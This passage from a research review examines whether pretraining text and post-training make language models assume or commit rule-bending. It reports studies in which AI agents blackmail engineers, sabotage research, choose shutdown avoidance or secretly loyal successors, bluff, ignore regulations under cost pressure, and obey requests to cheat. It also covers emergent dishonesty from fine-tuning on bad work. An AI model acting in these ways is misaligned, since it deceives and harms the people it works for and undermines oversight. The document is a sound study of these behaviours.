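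Base models were better at answering as individuals. In the largest pair, about 27% of the base model's answers would have had to change to match the human distribution, compared with 43% of the post-trained model's. The post-trained model was better at estimating the shares, with an error of about 19% compared with 22%, and the same was broadly true of one other pair. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the lowest estimation error, at 14%.

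If this pattern held for rule-bending, an assistant might give a reasonable estimate of how many employees pad their expenses, but make all 50 behave alike when asked to write 50 employees. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that when a post-trained model is asked to play a voter, it may be producing the Assistant character playing a voter, which narrows the range of responses. They add that post-training might also make outputs less varied without any character being involved.

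Post-training therefore seems to cause much of the sameness among the people that models simulate. The evidence that it also makes those people too virtuous is weaker. Wu and Shi tried to test this by running the base version of Gemma on the whistleblower scenario, but the comparison was uninformative because the base model rated texts that stated a motive only about half a point higher than texts that stated the opposite. The post-trained version's ratings differed by about two and a half points.

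The base model's internal readings for malice were no higher than the post-trained model's. If the base model had learned from text to assume malice, and post-training had removed that tendency, the base model's readings should have been higher. This weakly suggests that the tendency was already absent before post-training, but the evidence comes from one small model and one fictional doctor.

### The missing test

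The most useful test would compare base models' estimates of how often people cheat or commit petty offences with measured rates. A search found no such test. Work by Plečko and colleagues on drug surveys and arrest statistics comes fairly close, but its scores measure how far models were from the data, not whether they made people look better or worse.

A scenario in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also comes close to measuring how often a model assumes people break rules. The model plays someone who has shoplifted an item worth less than $20 and is filling in a questionnaire about personal behaviour. It can admit the theft, deny it or skip the question. In some versions, a banner says that 25% or 75% of earlier participants admitted to shoplifting. The scenario tests whether a model predicts that a thief will confess, but not how common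 it assumes theft is, because the prompt specifies that the person stole.

A model's estimates of how often people break rules can be compared with measured rates, such as those from the cheating experiments that Protte and Mir Djawadi review. But those results are published, so they may be in the model's training data. If the model repeated a figure from a psychology paper, that would reveal little about how novels, news and blogs had shaped its estimates. A new experiment with unpublished results would avoid this problem.

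Researchers would also need to ask in both of the ways that Grief-Albert and colleagues did. Suppose that half of the people who roll a one in a new die-roll experiment lie about it. If a base model wrote participants who lied 70% of the time and its post-trained version wrote participants who lied 20% of the time, the exaggeration would probably come from text, and post-training would have more than reversed it. If both models wrote participants who lied 20% of the time, the understatement would probably come from text. The base model's figure would still depend on what kind of document the prompt resembled.

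## Experiments that change training text and measure the model's conduct

To test whether training text changes a model's conduct, researchers can train models that differ only in their text, then give each the same opportunity to gain by breaking a rule. This is more direct than comparing a finished model with people, which can't show whether the text caused the difference. Researchers have run such experiments with text about AI systems, but apparently not with text about people who bend rules. The closest evidence comes from experiments that change other kinds of text, and from tests of what finished models do when being honest or following a rule puts them at a disadvantage.

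### Training on text about good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9% of the data. For two more, they kept all the web text and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

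The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that addressed it as an AI, described a situation and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it put goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown over what the developers wanted. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Each of these questions had nearly 3,000 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extended to situations the model had not read about. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

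| Training text | Matched questions | Unmatched questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples at the end only | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Good examples had a large effect, even on unmatched questions, and worked better than removing discussion of AI. Bad examples spread through training had a small effect on matched questions and none on unmatched ones. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance.

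The version given bad examples only at the very end of training provides better evidence that they do harm. It received about a tenth as many of these documents but chose the misaligned action far more often than chance. However, the slant of ordinary web text is present throughout training, so the six-point rise is probably a better guide to its influence than the 29-point rise.

### What survived post-training

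Tice and colleagues gave every version the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations. They then repeated the test, instructing each one to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples throughout still chose the misaligned action 25 percentage points less often than the model trained on unchanged text.

The model whose training text included bad examples throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on unchanged text, while the model whose text included them only at the end behaved worse. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But they trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the stranger results. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks, which developers of leading models use heavily, and multiple-choice answers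 are only a rough guide to what a model would do.

All of the added text was about AIs. If a document begins with a statement that the model is an AI, descriptions of AIs are directly relevant to how the model should continue it. Stories about employees who pad their expenses are much less relevant. The experiment therefore shows that the slant of text can affect a model's choices, but not that a model picks up human rule-bending from text.

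The effect may also be narrow. The good examples lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test, but scores for broader traits such as agreeableness hardly differed between versions. Post-training then removed most of the effect on those two traits.

### Stories, advice and villains

Anthropic tried something similar on larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe tests in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They gave a base model extra training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

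Tice and colleagues trained small models on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. These worked far less well than short documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest this is because stories use many words on scenery and plot, or because small models can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved in these tests because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in unfamiliar situations it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the slant of pretraining text matters most in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

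One of their datasets concerns people who are tempted to bend rules. In each conversation, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and Claude gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the model's own conduct as much as about 85 million tokens in which the AI faced the temptation. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles for it, the rate of misconduct was 19 times as high. The conversations taught the model how an assistant responds to rule-bending, but not how often people bend rules.

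Text about bad people might also shape a model through the characters it learns to imitate. The "toxic persona" pattern that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found in GPT-4o is one sign of this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in four open models, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most. Many of these were stories about villains and domination.

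Further training on those human-written documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but training on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The format may explain the difference, since a villain's speech in a novel is attributed to the villain, while an answer to a user's question comes from the Assistant. The machine-written phrasing could also be responsible. Vetter and colleagues were retraining finished assistants, so the far larger number of villains in pretraining text could still have an effect.

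### Fine-tuning on bad work

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics and wrong medical advice. The examples contained bad work but no stories about liars. The researchers then tested whether, in situations that rewarded it, the models would contradict what they otherwise stated as true, for instance by assuring a customer that a product under investigation for harmful substances was healthy.

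Dishonesty spread to these unrelated situations, but unevenly. On one test of honesty about facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57 after training on correct mathematics and 34 after training on wrong mathematics. Training on insecure code cut its score on a disinformation test from 71 to 37, but training on wrong mathematics raised it. On a test of deception, the model deceived in 34% of cases after training on seriously wrong medical advice and 22% after training on correct advice. The original model deceived in 27% of cases, so part of that gap arose because the correct advice made the model more honest.

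The paper claims that very little bad data is enough to make a model less honest. When wrong medical advice made up 1% of otherwise ordinary fine-tuning examples, the honesty score of Qwen2.5 7B fell by a quarter, though Llama's fell by only 8%. The deception test gives weaker support. It had about 180 questions, judging by the reported percentages. Qwen deceived on about 41 of them when 2% of the examples were bad advice, compared with 34 after the ordinary examples alone and 39 before any fine-tuning. Llama showed no clear increase in deception until bad advice reached 30%.

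Simple copying can't easily explain why training on wrong mathematics would make a model lie to customers, but the persona selection model can, since an assistant that gives harmful answers is probably untrustworthy in other ways. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) investigates how the spread of such lessons depends on the character that the training context brings out. The training examples here are answers in the assistant's own voice, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of training on a novel or news report in which somebody else behaves badly.

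### Agents under a costly regulation

Other studies measure conduct without changing the training text. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt included an instruction to keep costs down and an environmental regulation. The cheapest toner supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with the required environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly.

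When the prompt stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Adding a small fine made some models less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt mentioned a $2,400 fine and an "unlikely" audit, but was back at 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. The small fine equaled the saving from the cheapest supplier, so breaking the rule saved money on average unless an audit was certain.

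With more neutral wording, the small fine cut compliance from 93% to 40% in Kimi K2.5 and from 60% to 8% in Grok 4.1 Fast. When the prompt added that a similar company had been fined, Grok's compliance rose to 92%. News that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, statistically clear in only two models. Deadline pressure reduced compliance the most. With neutral wording and a small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when the employee said the order was urgent.

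People sometimes respond to fines this way too. In a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini, parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. A model could have learned this behaviour from accounts of business decisions, or from economists' writing about that study. It could also have just followed the instruction to save money, as post-training would encourage.

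The models' average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. They presumably all learned from much of the same web text, so its general slant can explain little of that range. Developers' descriptions of their post-training also didn't predict which models would comply. The averages exaggerate rule-breaking, because in a third of the conditions the assistant was told that certified suppliers were optional.

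The regulation appeared in the models' stated reasons in 96% of the 6,743 cases where they chose an uncertified supplier, which distinguishes them from most human rule-breakers. If the models had learned people's habit of leaving violations out of their writing, the regulation should have appeared less often.

### Bluffing without instructions

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models in simple two-player games. The model chose A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice, and then the other player chose. The prompt never mentioned deception, but every model misreported its choice in at least some versions.

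Eleven of the models sent inaccurate messages more often in a competitive game than in one where nobody could win anything. Eleven also sent them more often when the message arrived in time to influence the other player. The highest rate was about 50%. Random messages would produce the same rate, but they wouldn't become more accurate when lying stopped being useful. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained statistically significant in four models.

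A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced deception in eight models and eliminated it in GPT-4 Turbo. But bluffing in a competitive game breaks no stated rule, and people don't usually consider a poker player dishonest for doing it. The set-up could therefore explain much of the result.

Post-training probably matters as well. Versions of Qwen and Mistral models trained to reason step by step misled the other player much more than the ordinary versions. Each pair came from the same model family, so differences in pretraining text are an unlikely cause. Taylor and Bergen also suspect training details, but they stress that their evidence is only correlational. In contrast, *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest in moral dilemmas. Reasoning may help a model find whatever response suits the situation, which is a bluff in the game and the truth in the dilemmas.

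### The same cheating task for people and models

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people and models the same opportunity to cheat. Participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per spot. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, far more than in most die-roll experiments. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, so participants could suspect that the researchers saw them. Lying could also earn them at most 25 cents.

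In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report on their behalf. The researchers gave these instructions to language models and to 975 other people, who earned money for following them. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

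Both the models and people reported honestly when asked to, so the models were not generally more dishonest. They were more obedient, which post-training rewards. A model that copied how people behave in this position would have refused more often. The set-up also contributed, since a human agent may feel guilty about lying, and a sentence forbidding false reports often changed the models' answers. These models are also old, and current ones may refuse more.

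None of these tests of conduct included both base models and their post-trained versions, so they can't show whether text gave the models a tendency to cheat that post-training later weakened or strengthened.

### The missing experiment

In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), 395 people wrote advice for a die-roll task, some encouraging honesty and some encouraging lies. The researchers trained GPT-2 on each kind and showed its advice to other participants, who then reported their own rolls. They were studying how the advice affected its readers, so they didn't measure whether GPT-2 itself would cheat.

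A proper test would copy the design of *Alignment Pretraining* but vary how text portrays people. Researchers would keep all discussion of AI the same and add thousands of accounts of everyday situations, such as expense claims, train fares and exams. People would bend the rule in 10% of the accounts in one version and 60% in another. The accounts would match in length, genre and setting. Some pairs of versions should also differ in whether the narrator approves, because a model might learn more from the narrator's attitude than from how often people bend rules. Each version would need several training runs to separate real effects from chance.

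To measure beliefs, researchers would ask each model what share of employees pad their expenses and have it describe 100 employees filling in claims. To measure conduct, they would give it a receipt for $38, a form that accepts any amount up to $50 without proof, and a reason to want the money, without asking it to cheat. They would run this test once with the model playing an employee and once with it acting as an assistant, before and after giving every model the same post-training. They would also need to test offences that the added text never mentioned.

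| Result in the version with more rule-bending | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Higher estimates of padding, but no more padding by the model | Text changed beliefs only |
| More padding when playing an employee, but not as an assistant | The model copies conduct that fits the context |
| More padding as an assistant, including offences absent from the added text | The slant of text reached the default character |
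| A difference before post-training but none after it | Post-training removed the effect |

The computing required shouldn't rule this out. Each full training run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, but the versions that were given the added documents only at the end reused an existing model and needed just one billion more tokens. That approach would take little computing to show whether there is any effect, although it would probably exaggerate the influence of text spread throughout training.

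Machine-written accounts are easy to match, but the experiment with villains suggests that models may respond to them differently than to human writing. At least one pair of versions should therefore use real blog posts, news reports and forum threads, sorted by whether the people in them kept the rule.
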